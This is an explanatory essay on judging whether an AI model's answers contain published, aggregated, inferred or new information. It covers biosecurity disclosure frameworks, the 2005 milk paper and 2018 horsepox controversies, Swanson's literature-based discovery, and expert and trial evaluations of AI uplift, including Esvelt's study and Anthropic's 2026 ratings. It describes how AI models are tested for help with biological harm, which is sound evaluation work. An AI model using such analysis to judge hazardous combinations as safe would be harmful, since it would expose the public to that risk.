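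A second specialist checks the same answer without seeing these verdicts and disagrees on three claims. For claim 5, the second specialist finds a teaching kit's manual that lists all three storage temperatures on one page. For claim 9, they remember a tip in an old newsletter for school technicians, which someone had scanned as an image, so no text search would have found it. The first specialist looks at both documents and concedes both claims.

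The specialists disagree about claim 8 for a different reason. Both have read the same troubleshooting page, which warns against leaving plates in the incubator too long. The first calls the claim inferred because the page doesn't mention a class that meets every other day, but the second calls it published because the page gives the general rule. More searching can't settle this, so they have to agree on how to tell restating from inferring. They decide that applying a general warning to a particular timetable counts as an inference.

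| Verdict | First specialist | Second specialist | After comparing notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Aggregated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| New | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two agreed on 7 claims out of 10 before they compared notes, but some of that agreement could be luck, especially as both used "published" so often. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree on everything:

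Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the sum of the products of the two specialists' shares for each verdict: 0.4 × 0.7 for published, 0.2 × 0.1 for aggregated, 0.2 × 0.1 for inferred, 0.1 × 0 for new and 0.1 × 0.1 for wrong. The total is 0.33, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.55. With only ten claims, this figure is very rough, and one more disagreement would lower it to around 0.4.

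By the final count, all nine correct claims in the answer were already public, but the first specialist could not find four of them (4, 6, 7 and 9) using the student's vocabulary. A developer who reported only that "everything correct in the answer was already public" would be right about the documents but would omit what mattered most to this student, which was the difficulty of finding those four claims.

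### Where the check can fail

A specialist who finds nothing hasn't proved that nothing exists, as the technicians' newsletter showed. It is possible to estimate how much an empty search should count. Suppose the specialist starts out 70% confident that someone, somewhere, has published the tip about the beads. Suppose also that the search brings up eight of ten sentinel documents, so that it has about an 80% chance of finding the tip if the tip is public. After an empty search, the chance that it is public anyway is:

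(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 0.32

That is still almost one in three, and probably an underestimate, because specialists tend to choose sentinel documents they already know, which are likely to be easier to find than an obscure newsletter. "Not found in 30 minutes, by this person, in these sources" is therefore a more accurate entry than "unpublished".

The opposite error is to treat a specialist's quick success as evidence of what a novice could do. Using the student's own words in the first search helps somewhat, but the specialist still recognises a good result on sight, knows which websites to trust, and has the finished claim to search for. The student had only a plate with few colonies, and it is much harder to suspect from that plate that somebody refroze leftover cells than to confirm that they shouldn't be refrozen. Even the times in the "student's words" column are therefore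 likely to be too short, and only a test with real novices can show by how much.

The third problem is that the written record can be an information hazard, even if every entry comes from a public source. A table like the one in the classroom exercise, if completed for a dangerous procedure, would list the correct claims, the search terms that find them and the gaps that remain. Evaluators can reduce the risk by restricting who sees the record and publishing only their method, the totals and the level of agreement. But Atanda and colleagues report a warning from one member of their expert panel that information is very difficult to control after someone shares it with the government, even on a "need-to-know" basis. Restricting access also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts, because they can't see the claims.

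### RAND's disclosure framework

RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, faces this difficulty with its own work. Atanda and colleagues wrote their framework, which consists of two forms and a scoring system, to help the center decide whether to publish potentially hazardous information from its projects.

The project's lead researcher fills in the first form while drafting the proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. The researcher states whether the project is likely to discover a previously unknown type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing one. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher has to describe the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and ways to reduce the risk. A second part covers benefits, including those that would be lost if the center held the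 information back.

The second form has sixteen questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of starting work, and no later than the project's midpoint, because researchers often can't tell at the proposal stage what they will find. On this form they describe in more detail how novel and how accessible the information is. The forms are in separate files, so the paper doesn't give the exact wording of those two questions. "Accessible" could refer to any of the first three tests of availability, and the wording would presumably show which one.

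On the second form, reviewers answer four questions about likelihood, scored from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and four about consequences, scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They average each set, convert the averages to "anchored" scores, and look up the pair in a five-by-five matrix that sorts projects into low, intermediate, high and critical risk. In the paper's example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 put a project in the intermediate group. The researchers may then go ahead, but should publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. At high risk they would share results only with selected people, and at critical risk they would not do the research.

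Only eight of the sixteen questions are used in the matrix, so a finding that something was already public probably affects the result indirectly, by lowering a reviewer's estimate of likelihood. Two reviewers could agree that a fact is public and still score it differently, if one thinks public availability makes misuse easy and the other thinks one more copy makes no difference.

Atanda and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the matrix. Drawing on a 2008 critique of risk matrices by Louis Anthony Cox, they explain that a matrix sorts a continuous range of probabilities into a few boxes, which loses the most information when probabilities are small. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same score, but if the event would harm a million people, the expected harm is 100 people in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They therefore treat the matrix as one view of a project's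 risk, and recommend calculating expected harm more directly for unlikely but grave events. Many of the biological risks that worry people most fit that description, so the exception may apply rather often.

The team tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects, but the paper doesn't report how often two people gave the same answers. Researchers fill in both forms again at the end of a project, and reviewers compare the two sets of answers. However, the same team answers both times and, according to the paper, can copy its earlier responses. The comparison may catch an unexpected finding, but it can't show whether an independent specialist would agree. For difficult cases, the center can convene a separate review board, though the center's leaders make the final decision.

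### The milk paper of 2005

In 2005 the Stanford researchers Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu modelled the possible effects of terrorists contaminating the US milk supply with a toxin. The journal of the National Academy of Sciences accepted their paper, but the Department of Health and Human Services objected. Assistant Secretary Stewart Simonson wrote to the head of the academy that the paper was a "road map for terrorists", according to Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. The journal delayed the paper for four weeks at the department's request, then printed it "as originally accepted" (McCook, *publishes bioterror paper, after delay*).

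The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, defended the decision in an editorial that Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes. Alberts wrote that all the critical information a terrorist could use was "immediately accessible on the World Wide Web through a simple Google search". Reason's writer tried a one-word search, and the top result was a medical journal article on the same toxin. That article was about a different kind of attack, so it did little to confirm that the milk paper's particular claims were public.

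Even if Alberts was right about every individual fact, Wein and Liu had also built a mathematical model, and they combined many pieces of information to reach its conclusions about where the system was vulnerable. Under the check above, the inputs might count as published and the conclusions as inferred or new. Alberts also argued that publication would improve defences because science advances "through the combination of knowledge in unexpected ways". That argument is in tension with the reassurance about Google, because if combining known facts could teach defenders something, it could in principle teach an attacker too.

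The argument about defences doesn't depend on the information already being public, and it may have been the better reason to publish. Alberts wanted state governments and the public to know about the danger, and pointed out that other scientists were already preparing to challenge some of the paper's conclusions. Simonson's phrase also had a weakness, at least as the press quoted it, because calling a paper a road map doesn't identify which part of it wasn't already available.

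The case also shows why step 5 matters. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that dairy companies had changed their pasteurisation practices since 2001, and that Wein accepted the estimated toll might therefore be too high. Alberts agreed. A checker who matched the paper's inputs to older public documents could have marked them "published" without noticing that some were out of date.

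### The horsepox paper of 2018

In January 2018, PLOS One published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and colleagues, who had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which has been eradicated from nature. Critics feared that the paper would help someone bring smallpox back.

The publisher had already asked a committee of editors and outside experts to review the manuscript. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes the committee's conclusion that the paper contained nothing new "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". The committee said the researchers had used known methods, materials and knowledge from earlier work on other viruses, and it agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

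Gregory Koblentz, the biosecurity scholar who wrote the Pandora Report article, called this misleading, arguing that the researchers had described original solutions to several obstacles. Koblentz also objected to the word "specifically", because information about one virus can be relevant to a close relative even if nobody mentions the relative. On this view, the committee asked too narrow a question when it checked the manuscript.

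Other specialists disagreed in much the same way. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the World Health Organization's smallpox advisory committee, as saying that the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do", but adds that other virologists saw no major technical advance. Both reactions could be sincere and accurate, because Endy is an expert in engineering DNA, and someone who has spent a career on pox viruses might find obvious what he did not. New information, as defined earlier, is something a competent specialist could not readily infer, so the verdict can depend on which specialist the editor asks.

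The paper's defenders made different claims. Evans told a reporter that the technology was already "out there" and in use throughout biology, according to Michigan Public (2018). His claim was about general methods, and it could be true even if applying them to this virus took new knowledge. Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor, called the concern valid but argued that the publication made no major change to the likelihood of smallpox returning (*Synthetic viruses*, Thiel, 2018). An editor could hold that view and still concede that parts of the paper were new, because new information doesn't always remove the obstacle that stops people.

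Inglesby thought it ill-advised to put the full details in one manuscript, even if the paper was no great advance. This is an objection to aggregation and doesn't depend on the information being new. The committee's published statement concerned new information and did not address that objection.

Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced four opinion articles on the affair, including those by Thiel and Inglesby and one by two of the paper's authors. The articles set out the positions clearly but could not settle the factual part of the dispute because, as Inglesby complained, the committee had not published its deliberations. Outsiders don't know whether its members went through the manuscript claim by claim, what they searched, or whether they all began with the same view. Publishing a full list of claims and sources might have been hazardous, but the committee could have described its method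 and said how many of its members specialised in this family of viruses.

### When the methods section is already public

A protocol article often gives fuller instructions for a method already described in an ordinary paper, so its writers can correctly say that the method was public. *Making Security Viral*, which Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues wrote as members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, rejects this as a sufficient defence. The paper responds to a journal's publication of a detailed protocol for making a dangerous virus. It argues that protocols lower the barriers for newcomers to a field, which is normally what makes them valuable. A protocol can therefore add risk even where it reports no new discovery.

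They propose that reviewers weigh the risks and benefits of publishing the full protocol against those of leaving readers with only the existing methods sections, rather than ask whether the method is public. If the journal declined the protocol, the earlier papers would remain available and scientists could still ask each other for details. AI evaluators define uplift in a similar way, but they assess a model instead of a protocol.

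Good evidence supports part of the argument. The cancer replication project showed how much methods sections leave out, so a full protocol must usually add something. How much it adds for a novice is less certain, because even that project's trained staff often had to change their detailed protocols once they began. Mackelprang and colleagues say the protocol they criticise makes the work feasible for people with minimal training, but they offer no test of this.

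The recommendation also makes work harder for legitimate scientists. Well-connected researchers can ask a colleague for the missing details, but those at poorer or more isolated institutions may depend on the published protocol. Mackelprang and colleagues expect that reviewers would seldom call for rejection and would more often ask for explicit safety and security warnings. They also want journals to publish an account of the security review. They accept that this could attract the wrong readers, but argue that it could also alert authorities who could intervene.

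### How often do specialists agree?

Mackelprang and colleagues recommend three to five security reviewers for each such protocol because experts often disagree about biological threats, and they don't want a decision with global consequences to rest on one or two people's views. They cite a 2015 article by Boddie and colleagues, *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, as evidence of the disagreement, but don't give a rate of agreement. They suggest that reviewers who reach different conclusions discuss them with each other and the editors.

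Disagreement about the size of a threat is a poor guide to disagreement about whether a fact is public. Judging a threat involves forecasting what people will do, and specialists may never find out who was right, but a single document can settle whether a fact is public. Specialists might therefore agree much more often on "published" than on "dangerous", but neither NSABB nor the RAND team reports how often they agree on either, and the kappa of 0.55 above is an invented example.

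Indirect evidence suggests that consistency is a problem. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the idea of dual use had failed to clearly identify which research needs extra scrutiny. *mitigating risks from dual use research*, from the US think tank IFP, notes that institutions use different definitions and recommends that the National Institutes of Health check a sample of the institutions' reviews. People who disagree about which papers to examine may still agree about what those papers contain, but nobody seems to have measured this.

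Journal decisions look far more uniform. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors who received papers on making viruses more harmful or transmissible almost always published them in full, often with an editorial on the scientific benefits. The editors may still have disagreed about novelty. Under a US policy dating from 1985, research results were either open or classified, with little room for anything in between, so even an editor with serious doubts might have published in full.

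The right way to combine several reviewers' verdicts depends on what they disagree about. If the question is whether a document exists, a majority vote makes no sense, because one reviewer who produces the document settles it even if four others missed it. If each reviewer searches independently and has a 60% chance of finding an obscure source, the chance that at least one finds it is 94% with three reviewers (1 − 0.4³) and 99% with five. The true figures would be lower because people with similar training tend to search in the same places. This is a reason to include a librarian or a school technician as well as another professor. If the question is whether a claim goes beyond its sources, or whether a novice could use it, producing a document can't settle the disagreement. The reviewers then need a written rule, and an editor or evaluator needs to see how they split, not just the majority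 verdict.

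## When does combining published facts produce something new?

Two specialists can find the same sources for an AI model's claim and still disagree about whether the claim goes beyond those sources. To agree, they need a way to tell when combining published facts produces something new. Information scientists have studied such combinations since the 1980s, and patent examiners and officials who handle state secrets apply legal rules to them.

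### Undiscovered public knowledge

In his 1986 essay "Undiscovered public knowledge", Don Swanson of the University of Chicago argued that scientists can publish every part of an argument without anyone drawing the conclusion. One set of articles links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody links A to C, because the people who read the first set don't read the second.

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes shuts down in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a later article about software for this kind of search, describes the steps. Swanson began with articles on Raynaud's (A) and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff (B). Swanson then looked for articles on B whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil (C) made blood less thick and red cells more flexible.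 Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's. The conclusion takes one step once the two sets of articles are side by side, but nobody had proposed it before, according to Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

Researchers in this field distinguish open from closed discovery. In open discovery, a person starts with A alone and looks for any C worth linking to it. In closed discovery, the person already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for a B that would explain it. Anyone who checks a finished claim is doing closed discovery, which is much easier. A specialist who reads that fish oil may help Raynaud's patients can look up both terms, find the connection in an afternoon and decide that it was obvious. Someone who started with only Raynaud's would have had thousands of foods and drugs to consider.

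The example also shows a gap in the definition of new information as something a competent specialist could not readily infer from published work. A Raynaud's specialist who had never read about fish oil could not have inferred the link, but could have done so in minutes if given the right articles. Whether the link counts as new therefore depends on whether the specialist has to find the articles or is given them.

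### What later testing found

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil in a small trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They cooled the patients and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47.

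The benefit appeared only in patients with the primary form of the condition, not in those whose symptoms came from another disease. Among patients with the primary form who had had an attack in the first test, an attack could no longer be triggered in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. These groups are so small that if one patient in each had responded differently, the result could have been 4 of 11 against 2 of 9, which would be much weaker evidence of a benefit.

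Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for the idea that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. That is fair, but the trial doesn't show that only a search like his could have produced the hypothesis. The Albany team said they ran the trial because fish oil helps blood vessels respond when tissue is short of blood, so they may have reached the idea by a different route. Later evidence on the treatment is thin. ConsumerLab's *Supplements for Raynaud's*, a consumer guide, mentions a 2016 observational study in which people who consumed more fish oil had attacks just as often and for just as long. An observational study can't overturn a controlled trial, but the original inference looks at best partly right.

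Other researchers have repeated Swanson's search with better tools. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of this work, Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay confirmed the fish-oil link in 1996 by analysing the abstracts of articles rather than just their titles. The review criticises later researchers for nearly always evaluating their methods by rediscovering Swanson's first findings. Rediscovering them is weak evidence that a method can find anything else, because its designers knew the right answer when they built it.

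### Too many possible links

A bigger difficulty is that almost anything can be linked to almost anything else. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched nearly 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, for 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other items. Two items counted as linked if they appeared in the same title or abstract. The search found 10.9 million links, an average of about 193 per item. If each of an item's 193 neighbours also had 193 neighbours, the item would have about 37,000 indirect links, a third of the number of items in the network. Many of those paths would overlap, but very common terms add far more links, and "blood" alone appeared in 17.5% of the records.

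Wren concluded that inferable links are extremely abundant and that the hard part is telling which ones are informative. The paper scores a direct link by how much more often two items appear together than chance would predict:

Strength = P(A and B in the same record) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

If A and B each appear in 10% of records and are unrelated, they should appear together in 1% of them, which gives a strength of 1. If they appear together in 3%, the strength is 3. For an indirect link from A to C through B, one of Wren's methods assumes the link is only as strong as the weaker of the two direct links, and averages the results over every B that A and C share. This method matched the strength of known relationships better than the alternative in the paper. It gives little weight to a path through "blood", because that word appears alongside nearly everything.

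The score still can't show whether C helps A, harms it or has no effect. A person or a model has to read the articles to work that out. A simple program could generate millions of unpublished links, so a language model that proposes a few has done something useful only if they are much better than a random sample of those millions.

### Novelty and obviousness in patent law

Patent examiners treat novelty and obviousness as separate questions, which people often merge when they argue about AI. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier document discloses all of it. If no single document does, the examiner can still refuse the patent if a skilled person would have found the invention obvious, and may combine several documents to show this.

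A document must do more than name an invention to defeat its novelty. The US Patent and Trademark Office explains in its examiners' manual, under *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), that the document must enable a person of ordinary skill in the field to make the invention without "undue experimentation". The manual gives the example of a breeder whose roses had appeared in colour in several catalogues more than a year before the patent application. A court held in 1962 that the catalogues had not put the roses in the public domain, because they lacked the information on grafting that a plant breeder would have needed to reproduce them. Thirty years later, the office's appeal board reached the opposite conclusion about a variety of cotton, because publications had described the plant and anyone could buy the seeds and grow it.

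Under these rules, a paper can publish a fact without enabling anyone to use it, and the same paper can become enabling when the necessary material goes on sale. An evaluator who matches an AI model's answer to an old paper should therefore check whether the paper would have let a reader do the same things as the answer. The manual adds that a non-enabling document still counts towards obviousness for whatever it teaches, so an incomplete paper can still be evidence that something was public.

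Some features of patent law transfer badly. It tests whether a document would enable a skilled practitioner, so a document can pass and still be useless to a novice. Examiners also don't require proof that what the document describes is effective, whereas an AI model's answer has to be correct to count as information at all. And they may presume that an earlier document enables a skilled reader until the applicant shows otherwise. This is reasonable when the applicant knows the invention well and has good reason to produce the evidence. If AI developers adopted the same presumption, they would be assuming the conclusion that suits them, and outsiders would seldom have the access needed to rebut it.

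### Compilations and state secrets

Officials in the United States can classify a collection of facts even if each fact is unclassified. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows this if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not already reveal. That association must itself meet the ordinary standard for classification, which includes an identifiable harm to national security. In *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office confirmed in August 2026 that the order still defines the classification rules.

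The classification order's criterion is whether items reveal something together that they don't reveal separately, which is close to the distinction between aggregation and inference. A hall booking, a bakery receipt and a list of phone calls may each be unremarkable, but together they reveal a surprise party. Three bakery receipts reveal only repeated purchases. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials couldn't normally use it to classify a chatbot's summary of journal articles. It is useful here mainly for its criterion.

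The criterion doesn't quite settle how to treat selection, though. Suppose a food critic copies twenty restaurants from a directory of 10,000. The list contains only published addresses and states no relationship between them, but readers learn something from the critic's choice that isn't in the directory.

A court faced this problem in 1979, when the US government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the defendants argued that the article contained only information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that the core of the article had never been published, and that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Warren read sworn statements from experts on both sides and found that the article contained concepts that were not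 public. He added that, even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed expertise to tell which facts were relevant and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses.

Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, because that would take a large industrial base and many skilled people. He was concerned that it could save a country time by offering a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was a team of physicists in the 1930s who overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, and no one in their field noticed for about a year. Warren also found that not all the data was public "in the same fashion", a phrase that resembles "substantially similar form" in the recent state laws on AI.

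The court blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after about six months, before a higher court had decided who was right. *At Last*, an editorial in the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, celebrated the outcome and said the supposed secrets had been available in public libraries and scientific journals all along.

Both sides may have had a point. Once Morland had written the article, a critic could match its statements to library books, but the matches could not show how hard it had been to choose those statements from everything else in the library. The same problem affects the claim-by-claim check of an AI model's answer. A specialist can correctly mark every claim "published" and still miss the model's main contribution, the selection of those claims, because the selection isn't itself a claim.

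### Four tests for an AI model's answer

Together, these cases suggest four questions to ask about an answer:

1. Does one source state it, in a form that would let the same reader act on it?
2. Would a competent specialist reach it if given the sources?
3. Does the answer select the right facts and discard the wrong ones?
4. Does it still hold when someone checks it?

The first two determine what kind of information the answer contains. The onion-root exercise provides an example of each kind:

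| What the answer says | Does one source state it? | Would a specialist with the sources reach it? | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the root in the acid for the time on the worksheet | Yes | No reasoning needed | Published |
| The acid timing, stain strength and pressing technique, together on one page | Each part, but not the whole page | No new conclusion to reach | Aggregation |
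| Don't dry these slides on that warmer, because its lowest setting is hot enough to fade the stain | No | Yes, within minutes | Inference from public facts |
| One variety of onion gives twice as many dividing cells | No | No | New information, if true |

An evaluator who skips the first question may mistake an old result for a discovery, as some people have when announcing AI discoveries. The second question is hard to answer by introspection, because a specialist who has read the answer can't forget it. It is better to ask specialists who haven't seen the answer, and to vary how much help they get.

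Suppose an evaluator asks 60 biology teachers why a class's stained slides keep fading, and gives them an hour. One group of 20 has only the web. Another gets a folder of 30 documents about slides, which includes the stain leaflet and the manual for the slide warmer. The last group gets just the leaflet and the manual. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| What the teachers had | Solved it |
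|---|---|
| The web | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| A folder of 30 documents | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| The two documents that matter | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Nine in ten teachers manage the reasoning once they have the right pair of documents, so that step is easy. Having the sources in one folder raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, and knowing which two to read raises it by another 50. A folder of 30 documents contains 435 possible pairs, most of which yield nothing useful. If an evaluator tested only the teachers who were given the right pair, the model's answer would look obvious, whereas testing only those without the folder would make it look like a remarkable insight. Neither result alone would show that most of the difficulty was in choosing the documents.

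For the third question, an evaluator can count. Say the folder contains 40 pieces of advice about slides, of which 5 concern fading, and the model's answer gives 6 pieces, including 4 of those 5:

Relevance = relevant facts included ÷ all facts included = 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

Coverage = relevant facts included ÷ all relevant facts = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

A student who printed the whole folder would get 100% coverage but only 12.5% relevance. The counts also need judgement, because an answer with good scores may still be useless if the one fact the model left out is the temperature at which the stain fades. Sources also conflict. For example, two worksheets may give different timings because they use acid of different strengths. Someone who copies the timing from one and the acid from the other will ruin the slides, even though both facts are true.

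The fourth question can change the answers to the others. The fish-oil hypothesis was a sensible inference in 1986, but the trial supported it for only one of the two forms of the disease. An evaluator can test the advice about the warmer with a spare slide, but nobody should test a dangerous procedure this way.

### Esvelt's study of an unpublished assessment

Testing whether a model can draw a conclusion that nobody has published is hard, because the tester needs to know the right answer before the public does. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) reports a small experiment done in a rare case where this was possible. Esvelt had co-written a 299-page assessment of a possible biological threat, and ran the experiment before the assessment appeared in December 2024. The assessment reasoned from existing science to a conclusion that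 all 43 scientists who worked on it and a companion article had at first doubted. By the tests above, the conclusion was much more than aggregation, and it arguably counts as new information because competent specialists did not readily reach it.

Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the assessment, spent an hour answering three questions on its subject. Ten could use the model Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two had only the web. Esvelt also questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, while trying not to give away the answer. A 2010 magazine article was the baseline for what was already public. Model instances then graded everything out of 100 against a marking scheme based on the assessment.

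| Source of the answers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and the web (mean) | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with the web alone (mean) | 43.5 |
| The 2010 magazine article | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The biologists with the model would have done better on average by handing in the old article. Esvelt reports that most of them accepted a confident but misleading claim that Sonnet made early on. Esvelt instead kept asking the model for examples and telling it to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. Sonnet could therefore produce most of the reasoning, but only for a user who knew how to question it.

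From this Esvelt proposes that models pass through four stages for any given threat:

| Stage | Who can get correct reasoning from the model | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, not even an expert who knows about the threat | Haiku 3.5 |
| 2 | An expert who already knows about the threat | Sonnet 3.5 |
| 3 | An expert who doesn't know about it | None |
| 4 | A person without training | None |

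At Stage 2 the model provides little or no uplift, because the only people who can get the answer already have it. The stage matters as a warning, because if models usually reach it some time before Stage 3, developers could test them with experts who hold private concerns and add safeguards in time. But Esvelt accepts that the stages are points on a gradient, and that a new model might skip from Stage 1 to Stage 3 without giving that warning.

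The study can't support much more than the idea. The comparison group had only two people, so its mean of 43.5 could come from scores as far apart as 30 and 57. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the model made biologists worse. The gap between 80 and 5 is much larger and harder to dismiss, but it comes from one conversation with each model. Esvelt admits that the prompts may have leaked hints and that the two models may not have had equal help. Sonnet also chose the passages to be graded, including those from its own answers, and the graders were five copies of one model, so their judgments were not independent.

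Another problem is that Esvelt, unlike the other participants, knew the answer, and he also questioned the model more persistently. A better experiment would include biologists who didn't know the answer but were told to demand examples and make the model reconsider. If they scored 60, say, the obstacle would partly be the lack of a habit that anyone can learn, and the gap between Stages 2 and 3 would be narrower than it looks.

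No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, and the same questions would no longer work. The assessment has been public since December 2024, so a newer model could score highly by recalling it or looking it up. A repeat needs another unpublished conclusion, which can be harmless. Laboratories finish harmless studies every week, and a tester could ask biologists and models to predict the results before publication. That would measure the general ability to draw new conclusions from public facts. However, Esvelt cautions that success with one threat may not predict success with another, and success with harmless topics is even weaker evidence of success with threats.

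### What experts found in 2026 models

The closest recent evidence comes from AI developers' own tests. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that more than a dozen experts had rated its model Claude Mythos Preview from 0 to 4 on how much it might help someone cause biological or chemical harm. A score of 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 1 means it combines published work in a rudimentary way, as a junior specialist might. A score of 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

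The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The experts praised the model's ability to combine published research, sometimes across several fields, but found it weaker when the work needed a new approach. They also thought it was overconfident and poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

By June, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Mythos 5, still fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, agreed that this version probably remained below the threshold. The reviewers worried that the conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgment of a few experts, possibly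 fewer than ten. With so few, the choice of experts could affect the result as much as a change in the model.

### Do rearranged public facts add risk?

Some people argue, with good reasons, that a model which only rearranges public facts adds no risk. Teachers, librarians and people who write review articles rearrange public facts for a living, and treating a summary as equivalent to a discovery would make much ordinary scholarship look dangerous. A determined person can also gather the facts without help, as Morland did. A model can even set back the user's project by choosing the wrong facts and presenting them persuasively, as happened to most of Esvelt's biologists. And for many procedures the main obstacle is the lab work, where a well-organised summary may not help much.

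The opposing view is that finding, selecting and ordering the facts is often most of the work. Connecting fish oil with Raynaud's required no new experiment, but specialists on both sides had not made the connection. Wren's millions of possible links also support this view, since a list of everything that might be relevant is nearly useless to someone who can't rank it. Order matters too, because a person who learns early that an approach is a dead end saves the time they would have spent on it, even if the warning was published decades ago. Anthropic's scale reflects this view, because a model can reach 2 by saving experts time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields, without producing any new ideas. The company treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic technical training to make known weapons.

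The first view is most convincing for a specialist working within one field, who already knows which papers matter. It is weakest for people working outside their own field, including experts. An immunologist who needs a result from soil chemistry may lack the right search terms and be unable to tell a sound paper from a poor one. A model that supplies both could save weeks without providing anything a soil chemist would find new. As the example of the teachers with the fading slides suggests, one can test a particular case by comparing how well people do with the web and with the right documents. The more the documents improve their results, the more a model that only gathers and sorts public facts could help them.

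## What do tests of people with internet access alone show?

The most direct way to measure a public baseline is to give people a task and internet access, then count how many succeed. This shows how well people do, which a specialist who traces claims to their sources has to guess.

### How a trial measures the baseline

In a hypothetical test, 60 beginners each try to make a clear slide of an onion root. A researcher randomly assigns 30 of them to use only the internet and the other 30 to use both the internet and an AI model. Each slide is marked only with a code number, so the teacher who judges whether it is clear doesn't know which group it came from. If 9 people in the internet-only group and 12 in the other group succeed, the public baseline for these beginners is 30% and the AI model's uplift is 10 percentage points.

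Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an AI model may also be keener or better educated than those who don't. The code numbers hide who used the model, so a teacher who expects AI to help can't mark those participants generously. But the participants know whether they have the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who have run trials of this kind in biology and other fields. Some of them pointed out that the results may reflect what participants expect of AI as well as what the model can do.

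The internet-only score covers all five tests of availability at once, so the score alone doesn't show whether a beginner who failed searched badly, misread a worksheet or smeared the slide. Researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got.

Luck also affects the score. With 30 people in each group, the 95% interval for the uplift in the onion example runs from about −14 to +34 points, so the model might have made the beginners do worse. Researchers often report a P value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. In a small trial, a result that isn't significant usually leaves open whether the model made a difference.

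### Early tests of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of two trials that appeared in early 2024, a RAND exercise in which teams played attackers and wrote plans. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, the researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). The models dated from summer 2023.

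RAND's researchers concluded in their abstract that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The study had only 15 teams, of several types, so the researchers could have detected only a very large change. Walsh (2024) argued that neither this study nor OpenAI's should be treated as conclusive, and that both would be more useful as guides to designing better studies.

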